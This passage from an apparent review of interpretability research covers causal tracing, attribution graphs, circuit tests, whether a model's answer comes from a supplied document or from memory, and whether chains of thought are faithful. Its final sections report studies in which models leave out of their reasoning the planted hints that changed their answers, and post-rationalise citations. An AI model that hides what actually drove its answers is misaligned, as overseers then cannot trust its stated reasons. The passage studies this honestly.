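Given these results, a large tracing effect at layer 17 is not a good reason to edit layer 17, and a successful edit at layer 6 is not good evidence that layer 6 held the fact. The second point matters more for explanations, because many researchers had used edits to confirm where a model stores a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at other layers, so many layers *could* store a fact although only some do. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. If that conjecture is right, a successful edit at a middle layer cannot confirm that the layer held the fact before the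 edit.

The direct findings of causal tracing still hold. Restoring a representation at the subject brings back the answer in a damaged run, and Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows where representations carry factual information. They conclude that tracing and editing bear on different questions. They note that they tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

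One reply is that a better account of the mechanism does help with editing a model, if success means more than a changed answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the components that look up a fact about a subject from those that extract the requested property, much as Geva and colleagues do. In two Gemma models and a Llama model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits confined to the lookup components were more robust than edits in places chosen by other localisation methods. Rewording the prompt brought back the old answer less often, and retraining the model on half of the old facts restored less of the other half, or none of it. The other methods had mostly changed the extraction components, which may leave the fact in place and only stop the model from stating it. This supports the distinction between lookup and extraction, but it does not make causal tracing a better guide to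 which layers to edit.

Results about facts may also not extend to other kinds of knowledge. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025), a small study using activation patching, reports that factual recall is localised while associative reasoning depends on representations spread through the model.

### Attribution graphs

A feed-forward layer does many things at once, so it is a coarse unit for an explanation. A single neuron is often no clearer, because it can respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers from features that people can often interpret. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. A training penalty keeps most features inactive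 on any given token.

Replacing the feed-forward layers with these features gives a replacement model. The best one for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To leave out easy cases, the test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. An explanation of the replacement model would therefore often describe a model that behaves differently from the original.

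To match the original model more closely on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms, which are the differences between what the original feed-forward layers produced and what the features reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one) at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is also no evidence for the features, because if they were useless, the error terms would be larger and the output would still be identical.

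An attribution graph shows how the parts of this local model affect each other. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The strength of an edge is the activation of the node it starts from times the weight of the connection. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. In an invented example, a feature for saying "Austin" might get 5 from features for Texas, 3 from features for saying a capital and 1 from error terms. Nobody can interpret the input from error terms. A program then removes unimportant nodes, typically leaving a tenth of them and losing 20% of the explained behaviour, and researchers group similar features by hand.

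*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital. The graph contained both a direct path from Dallas to "Austin" and a two-step path, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

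The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the path by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it output answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, it output "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not respond this way.

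The graph for a one-step fact somewhat resembles the account of Geva and colleagues. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found that one path starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts from the name and promotes basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other path.

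Lindsey and colleagues also traced a medical answer. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, among other symptoms, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the other condition the model had represented. In a third case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing two diagnoses against each other.

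### Why a model answers when it does not know

Attribution graphs may also explain some hallucinations. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. According to the graph, "can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks something. When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers activate and suppress the "can't answer" features.

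When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". A model could therefore hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model does not know the requested fact.

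However, activating the features for unknown names in the question about Jordan did not make the model refuse. Other interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, which seems right. An intervention that pushes features far outside their usual range is weaker evidence of what those features do when the model runs normally.

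### How far the graphs match the model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas case is good evidence that a model can recall a fact in two steps, but it doesn't show how often models do this.

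Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically. They compared the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). They diverged considerably over further layers, even more in size than in direction, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

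Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is guaranteed by the method. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on other features before that layer must match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap. A graph shows what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the source token. This is a serious omission for factual recall, because attention from the last position to the subject is the extraction step in Geva and colleagues' account.

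The design of the transcoder also affects the explanation. When the model was prompted for the country that goes with Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed Copenhagen features activating one another across successive layers and reinforcing features for Denmark. The cross-layer version merged the repeated features into one early layer.

| Measure, each for one example prompt | Cross-layer transcoder | Separate transcoder for each layer |
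|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt to answer | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score (share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features, not errors) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score (share of influence on the answer that runs from the prompt through features alone) | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer graphs are simpler and leave less to error terms, which can make them more plausible. But if the original model builds up its answer through that chain of reinforcement, the simpler graph is less faithful because it misrepresents that process, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

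Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets other researchers make these graphs for open models. Some later work has tried to rely less on personal judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of features, which saves labour but cannot correct a graph that misdescribes the model. It also describes a study by Hanna and Ameisen of whether models plan rhymes. The study requires that the model represent the planned word before writing it and that this representation affect what the model writes, and either condition could turn out false. A claim about facts could take the same form. For the prompt about Dallas, a researcher would predict, before running the test, that Texas features appear before the answer and that changing them changes the answer.

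### Testing a proposed circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. They test it by ablation, which means replacing a component's activations with uninformative values, and usually look for three properties:

- *Faithfulness.* With everything outside the circuit ablated, the model should still do the task. A common score is (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing), where each word stands for performance on the task and "nothing" means that every component is ablated.
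- *Completeness.* Removing any part of the circuit should have the same result whether the rest of the model is working or ablated.
- *Minimality.* Every component in the circuit should matter, at least once certain others are gone.

Faithfulness in this sense is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation. It shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself, but not whether other components also produce it in the full model.

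Completeness needs its own test because a circuit can be faithful while omitting backup components. In an invented example, a model favours "Paris" over "Rome" by 4 points, all supplied by pathway A. Pathway B contributes nothing while A works, but supplies 3 points when A is removed. A researcher who ablates A sees the lead fall only from 4 to 3 and may conclude that A contributed just a quarter of it. A circuit containing only A gets a perfect faithfulness score but fails the completeness test, because removing A leaves a lead of 0 in the circuit and 3 in the full model. Adding B makes the circuit complete, and B passes the minimality test because removing it changes the lead once A is gone.

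Whether B belongs in the explanation depends on the question. A alone explains how the model produced "Paris" this time, but anyone who wants to remove the fact from the model also has to deal with B. Ameisen and colleagues similarly argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if it isn't necessary for the answer, because they often saw several mechanisms contribute to an answer in parallel.

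The choice of ablation can completely change a circuit's score. For example, a component outside the circuit might always output 10, and a later one might pass on only the part of its input above 10. The circuit adds 4, so the later component receives 14 and passes on 4. If a researcher sets the constant component to zero, the later one receives 4 and passes on nothing, so the circuit scores 0%. Replacing the constant with its average value, which is also 10, gives a score of 100%. Setting activations to zero can therefore damage a model in ways unrelated to the task. Geva and colleagues used zeros to test the enrichment of the subject, so some of the 88% drop could be damage of this kind, although zeroing attention had a much smaller effect.

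A circuit's score also depends on which prompts the researcher averages over. An average over questions about capitals still contains the information that a capital should come next, so a circuit for "The capital of France is" can leave out the components that handle "capital" and still score well. An average over ordinary text contains almost none of that information, so the circuit has to include those components to score well.

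Patching only part of an activation, such as its value along one direction, can also create an effect that the model does not normally use. Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, but later layers do not use it. The second would make "Paris" more likely if it were 1, but it is 0 for both countries. The component therefore does not help the model tell the countries apart.

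| Run | First number (ignored) | Second number (used) | Effect on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | None |
| Italy | −1 | 0 | None |
| Italy, with the whole activation from France | 1 | 0 | None |
| Italy, with only the diagonal value from France | 0 | 1 | Raises its probability |

In the last row, the researcher patches along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise together. To match France's value in that direction, the researcher adds 1 to both of Italy's numbers. The countries' difference in the ignored number has now changed the number that later layers use, so the researcher may believe that the model stores the country along the diagonal.

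The third row reveals the error, because replacing the whole activation has no effect. The same check would be useful for the swap from Texas to California, which also changes the model along chosen directions. If a researcher copied the whole activation from the Oakland prompt at the same place and the model still answered "Austin", the "Sacramento" result would be much weaker evidence that the model normally recalls the capital through the state.

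## Did the answer come from the supplied document or from memory?

The prompts in the recall experiments did not contain the answer, so the model had to rely on its weights. When a system supplies a document with the question, the model may also be able to read the answer there. Many such systems attach a citation to each statement, and a reader would naturally assume that the model found the statement in the cited document.

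### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties of citations that earlier studies had not consistently separated. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that document. If a model answers "Paris" from memory and then cites a retrieved article because it also names Paris, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. A citation can also be faithful but incorrect. For example, a model might read that Lyon was the capital of Roman Gaul, conclude that Lyon is the capital of France, and cite that passage for its answer.

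Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control to an existing method and found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The two figures are hard to compare because 57% is a maximum and the control may have changed what counted as unfaithful.

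Khan and Bhuyan also compared a model with three search agents made by training that model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The agents post-rationalised about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. This is to be expected, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether the agent read it or remembered it.

Readers who only want to know whether a statement is true can check a correct citation even if it is unfaithful. Faithfulness matters more to people who need to predict what the model will do when the documents change. If a company rewrites its refund policy, a model that had been answering from memory may keep stating the old rule.

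### Passages that contradict the model's memory

Studies that give a model a passage contradicting its memory have reached very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two of them. In Longpre and colleagues (2021), models ignored the passage about 47% of the time, while in Xie and colleagues (2024), they followed it about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text still fitted the old name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to how coherent the passages were, but did not test that explanation directly.

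Jeripity Venkata tested whether it matters that the model has already given its own answer. The experiment used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and one false sentence for each, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The director was Gus Trikonis.) In one condition, the model saw the false sentence and the question together. In another, it first answered without the sentence, then saw its own answer in the conversation, a notice that a new source disagreed, and the false sentence.

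| Share of answers that followed the false sentence | Shown at once, obscure subjects | Shown at once, famous subjects | After the model's own answer, obscure subjects | After the model's own answer, famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
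| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

"Obscure" subjects are the third with the fewest Wikipedia views, and "famous" subjects are the third with the most. Models that had already answered were less likely to give up their answers when the subject was famous, although the effect was tiny for Gemini. Part of the difference may come from questions the models could not answer correctly anyway. Without any false sentence, they got only 40% to 62% of the questions right, and a model that cannot name the director of an obscure film has no correct answer to keep. DeepSeek's rates are also low partly because a quarter of its replies in the second condition were evasive, giving neither the false answer nor its own.

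Instructions had a much larger effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. The second instruction also included a warning that the document might contain errors, which probably lowered these rates. Even so, a model can give opposite answers about the same fact and passage under different instructions, so an explanation of which source it used has to be specific to the prompt.

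Sun, Bai and Dredze (*Task Matters*, 2025) varied both the task and how believable the contradiction was. They first asked each model the same question in several wordings and kept only the answers that stayed the same. Then they supplied passages that agreed with the answer or contradicted it, either believably or absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the believable contradiction might be that Mars's gravity made them, and the absurd one that a dance party did.

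Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a believable one. It also had trouble ignoring its memory. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 percentage points lower with absurd contradictions than with agreeing passages.

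GPT-5.5 resisted contradictions much better than this in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, but the difference may be due more to the passages than to the models. Jeripity Venkata used a single false sentence, whereas Sun, Bai and Dredze used longer passages from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer. A model has less reason to keep its original answer when good sources support a different one.

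A conflict between document and memory can also distort how a model grades answers. In one of Sun, Bai and Dredze's examples, a passage says that people can treat toothache at home and recommends motor oil. GPT-4o was asked whether an answer based on this passage matched the expected answer, "Yes", and marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. A model that checks whether citations are correct could make the same kind of mistake.

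### When the passage and the memory agree

Conflict tests provide little evidence about the ordinary case, in which a good passage agrees with the model's memory. If the model answers "Paris" with and without the passage, its answer with the passage may have come from the passage, from memory, or from both. Testing it with a passage that names Lyon only shows what it does in a conflict. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, note that no gold standard exists for cases where the passage and memory agree.

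Probabilities give a little more information. If the passage raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.98, it contributed something. If the probability is 0.98 with or without the passage, the source remains unclear.

A model's answer without a passage is also an imperfect guide to how much memory contributes when a passage is supplied. Jeripity Venkata reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues (2024) that models disregarded their trained answer in over 60% of cases when an unrelated passage came before the question. A model that recalls "Paris" when given only the question may therefore rely less on its memory when the prompt also contains a page of text.

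### Removing parts of the passage

Researchers can also remove parts of a passage to find out which ones affected the answer. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), masks sentences and scores each one by how much less likely the answer becomes. Removing one sentence at a time is the simplest approach, but it fails when two sentences contain the same information.

In an invented example, a user asks when the Beinecke Library opened, and two sentences in the supplied passage each give the year as 1963. The model gives "1963" a probability of 0.80 with either or both sentences in the passage, and 0.20 with neither. Removing either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.80, so each sentence gets a score of zero, even though together they raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.80.

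The remedy is to remove sentences in different combinations and fit a simple model to the results:

predicted probability = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if not, *x*₂ is defined the same way for the second sentence, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the sentences' scores. The best fit to all four combinations gives each sentence a score of 0.30, with *b* = 0.35. The table compares this with a passage in which the model needs both sentences, for example because one says that the library opened in the same year as a museum and the other gives the year the museum opened.

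| Sentences left in | Either suffices: actual | Either suffices: predicted | Both needed: actual | Both needed: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Only one | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

As with attribution scores for pairs of training documents, the fitted scores are the same in both cases, at 0.30 per sentence. Removing one sentence distinguishes the cases, because it changes the probability by 0 in the first and by 0.60 in the second. Ten sentences have 1,024 combinations, so in practice a researcher would test a sample of them.

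The model's memory is another possible source of the answer, and the researcher cannot delete it. If the model already knew that the library opened in 1963, the probability of that answer would stay high with both sentences deleted, and every score would be close to zero even if the model had taken its answer from the passage.

### Highlighted words

Some methods score individual words by how much they supposedly mattered to the model's answer. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues tested four of these methods in a study reprinted as a chapter of Sun's thesis. They could tell which source the model had used because each source gave a different answer. For example, a model may have learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, while one passage says Ankara and another says Calgary. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the first passage, so the highest-scoring words should be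 in that passage.

The tests used five open models with up to 7 billion parameters. One test measured simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's behaviour. A simple classifier used the five highest word scores to predict which source the model had used. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of uncertainty about the source that these scores removed, where 100% would mean that the source could always be identified from them.

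| Method | Score of a word | One passage that contradicts memory | Two passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | Drop in the answer's score when a blank replaces the word | 19.8% | 17.9% |
| Integrated gradients | Effect of the word on the answer, added up in small steps from a blank input to the real one | About 9% | Low |
| Attention | Attention to the word from the most influential head in the last layer | About 9% | Low |
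| MechLight | Attention to the word from the head, in any layer, that most favours the model's answer over its rival | 16.5% | 24.9% |

Even the best method left about three quarters of the uncertainty unresolved. MechLight did best overall, but it requires the rival answer in advance, which an ordinary user would not have. Integrated gradients and attention did badly here, although Sun, Atanasova and colleagues report that they score well on standard faithfulness tests, which remove the highlighted words or keep only those words.

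With two long passages, the methods also tended to favour one position regardless of content. Feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, and the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one, even after the researchers swapped the passages. Since the methods favoured opposite positions on the same models, at least some of the bias must come from the methods.

A method can identify the right passage without highlighting the answer within it. In 200 cases where the model had copied its answer from the passage but the method's top five words did not include that answer, the method often highlighted words such as "The", names near the answer, or question words such as "Who".

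### Reading the source from activations

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) looked for the source in the model's activations. They trained a probe (a simple classifier) on cases where only one source could supply the answer. Their dataset, AttriWiki, comes from Wikipedia passages:

1. Choose a name in the passage and ask the model for it in three ways without showing the passage. If the model gives the name even once, count it as known.
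2. If the name is known, delete it from the passage, so that the model has to recall it. If it is unknown, leave it in, so that the model has to read it, and delete a different name.
3. End the prompt with a cue such as "The [description] is called", and record the model's activations as it answers.

The probe takes a weighted average of the layers and measures it along one direction. At the first word of the answer, it scored 0.91 to 0.92 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Guessing scores about 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording alone revealed some of the difference between the two kinds of example. Without further training, the probe was also 92% to more than 99% accurate on two other sets of questions. When passages contradicted the model's memory, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, better than an earlier probe trained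 on such conflicts.

The probe might detect whether the model had memorized a name, or whether the answer appears in the prompt, rather than which source the model used. AttriWiki's labels can't rule out either explanation, because the names the model had to recall were always ones it had memorized, and the names it had to read were always in the passage. Brink and colleagues tested the first explanation on memorized facts that also appeared in the passage. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage, so it does not simply detect memorized facts. To test the second, they put the answer into an unrelated passage, where the model should have had to rely on memory. The probe's score fell to 0.724, which suggests that it partly detects whether the answer is in the prompt. This may also account for part of the 87.1%, and the true source of those answers is unknown.

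Even an accurate probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. A model might encode that the answer is in the passage, yet recall the answer from memory without using that information. Testing this requires intervening on the model, and Brink and colleagues point to other researchers' work on steering a model along a direction like the one the probe reads.

### Why one direction is not enough

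Brink and colleagues' probe returns a single number, so it cannot report that the model used both sources. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that this is a limit of any single direction. Suppose an activation contains an amount *c* of a signal from the passage and an amount *p* of a signal from memory. A measurement along one direction gives *ac* + *bp*, where *a* and *b* are fixed. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, the measurement is *c* − *p*:

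| Case | Passage signal *c* | Memory signal *p* | One measurement, *c* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, passage wins | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Conflict, memory wins | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Supportive: each source gives the full answer | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Complementary: each source gives part of the answer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither source contributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measurement distinguishes the two conflicts but gives the same result for the last three cases. Changing *a* and *b* does not solve this problem. As long as *c* and *p* both affect the measurement, increasing *c* by *d* and changing *p* by −(*a*/*b*)*d* leaves the result the same, so the result alone cannot determine both *c* and *p*.

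Islam and colleagues therefore use two perpendicular directions, one for the passage and one for the model's memory. They gave three open models the same questions and passages with different instructions (to use the passage, ignore it or consider it), and used activation patching to find the layers where these instructions took effect. They then trained the directions so that copying an activation's value along the first made the model give the passage's answer, and copying it along the second made it give the remembered answer. The models' answers aligned more with the passage direction when the passage conflicted with memory, and more with the memory direction when the passage supported it.

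Islam and colleagues support their claim that two directions are enough by reporting that two dimensions captured nearly all the variation in the activations at the answer. As they acknowledge, the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that carry knowledge, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. When they follow a longer explanation word by word, they also convert the two measurements into shares that add up to 1. Two equally strong signals and two equally weak ones then both become 0.5 and 0.5, which brings back part of the ambiguity that the second direction was meant to remove.

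The intervention is better evidence because Islam and colleagues removed the instruction and set the two signals directly, making one stronger than the other or both equal. In 83% to 96% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did with the corresponding instruction. Some of this agreement is automatic, because on supportive examples both sources lead to the same answer whatever the setting. A fair comparison would use only examples where the sources disagree and include random directions as a control.

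Islam and colleagues also steered a Llama model on 450 prompts and had a larger Llama model judge the responses. The number judged to contain hallucinations fell from 243 to 202 when they weakened the memory signal, to 221 when they strengthened the passage signal, and to 193 when they did both. Making both changes prevented 50 hallucinations, compared with 73 for an earlier method that adjusts other parts of the model. They accept that the memory direction is not the only or complete cause of hallucinations.

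Steering could also be tried on the hard case in which the passage and memory agree. While the model answers "Paris", a researcher would weaken the two signals separately and then together. If the model still answered "Paris" with either signal weakened alone, but not with both weakened, either source would have been enough, as with the two sentences about the library. The researcher would first have to check that the model can still answer questions that need neither source, such as which number comes after 1, 2, 3, when both signals are weakened.

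## Do a model's stated reasons show what knowledge it used?

The methods for telling memory from supplied text need repeated runs or access to a model's activations. A user can more easily ask the model how it reached an answer, or read the chain of thought it wrote before answering. The model's reply and its chain of thought are both stated reasons, meaning explanations that the model writes. But a model generates explanations token by token, like any other text, so it can produce a convincing one from what people usually write about such answers, even if it reached its own answer differently.

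Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds did not match the computation that Lindsey and colleagues traced with attribution graphs. For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel pathways that together gave 95. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training separately shaped the pathways that do the adding, without requiring the model to describe them.

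In this case the researchers could compare the explanation with a graph, though this graph has the limits of all such graphs. The model had answered in a single pass, without writing any steps it could report later. If it had written out the carrying before answering, the same description might have been accurate. Researchers don't have a graph for most answers, so they change something that should affect the explanation or the answer and check whether it does.

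### Inserting a decisive word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained one model to insert words into a question until another model's answer changed. They then checked whether the explanation for the new answer mentioned the inserted words. In one example, the model being tested compared a description of a musician in a black suit with the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral", meaning the description neither supports nor contradicts the statement. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person." This explanation failed the test because it did not mention "blue".

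A failure suggests, but doesn't prove, that the explanation leaves out something that affected the model's answer. The inserted word may have made the model rely on another part of the input, which the explanation then reports correctly. Atanasova and colleagues accept this possibility but expect it to be rare. A pass is weaker evidence, since an explanation that repeated the whole question would always pass.

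They also built a new question from each explanation's stated reasons and checked whether the answer stayed the same. One model explained a "neutral" answer by writing that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the first statement implies the second.

In the worst-performing setups, the researchers found an insertion that the explanation didn't mention for 37% to 59% of test items, depending on the dataset. The models were small and predate the current generation, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a newer version of the test for explanations of why a model rejected an option. If the model writes that the option lacks a certain fact, the experimenter adds that fact and asks again. If the reason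 mattered, this should change the choice more often than adding other text of the same length. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) questions whether tests that alter the input measure faithfulness at all.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought. Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), such models mention cues more often than models without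 this training.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 more recent reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. It works as follows:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Have another language model judge whether the chain of thought shows that the answer depended on the hint.

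Hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the chains acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model explained little of the difference. It also varied with the kind of hint:

| Claim made by the hint | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
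| A Stanford professor believes this answer is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how the chains are judged. A second procedure, which used keyword rules and a panel of three other models, gave an average of 82.6%. Its rate for the professor's hint was 97.3%, the highest of the five, whereas the first judge's rate for that hint was the second lowest. The keyword rules count any mention of the professor as acknowledgment, even if the chain doesn't say that the answer depends on the professor's opinion. The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in this study, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues, and Young thinks one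 reason is that the new hints were more explicit.

A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing in their answers what they had acknowledged in their reasoning. Brevity could also explain some of the gap, since the final answer to a multiple-choice question may contain hardly any reasoning.

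If a chain of thought omits the hint that the researcher planted, it has very probably left out a cause of the answer. Even if it mentions the hint, the rest of it could still be wrong. Because the hint is always in the prompt, the test gives no direct evidence about whether models correctly report what they recall from their weights.

### Damaging the chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. They cut the chain short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, then had the model answer from the altered version. If the answer changes, the model was using the text; otherwise, it could have reached the answer without the altered part.

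Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, used this kind of test to compare recall with reasoning. They gave four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, for which far less text is available. Half of the subjects, such as world religions, mainly require recall, and the other half, such as algebra, mainly require reasoning. In one version of the test, another model replaced a word in the chain with its opposite. The main measure was the fall in the log probability of the original answer:

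Δ log *p* = log *z* − log *z*′

Here *z* is the answer's probability with the original chain, and *z*′ is its probability with the altered one. For example, if *z* were 0.90 and *z*′ were 0.45, the natural logarithm of the probability would fall by about 0.69.

On recall questions, the one-word mistake lowered the answer's probability more than negligibly for 4% of English answers and 35% of Yoruba answers. On reasoning questions, it also affected more answers in languages with less text, but the effects were smaller, so the average effect hardly changed. Among recall questions that a model had answered in both English and Yoruba, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

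Resck and colleagues propose that models depend on the chain of thought when they cannot recall the answer directly. If so, a model may write several sentences before naming the capital of France and use none of them. The chain could still be accurate if it says that Paris is the capital and the model uses that same fact from its weights. Changing the chain to say Lyon would leave the stored fact intact, so the model would still answer "Paris".

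One result fits the proposal less well. Models were less confident in languages where they depended more on the chain, but within a single language their less confident answers did not depend on it more. Resck and colleagues argue that this is consistent with models lacking knowledge across a whole language. Another possible reason is that they measured confidence after the model had written its chain, which could have made it more confident.

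The results from Yoruba are also less certain than those from English, because the models produced a usable chain and answer for only 35% of questions in Yoruba, against 97% in English. The difference between recall and reasoning had the same direction in four stricter subsets of the data but was no longer statistically significant in three of them.

### Removing a step from the weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, address the problem that the model can restore from its weights whatever a researcher deletes from the text. They remove the information from the weights instead:

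1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and the researchers split the chain into sentences.
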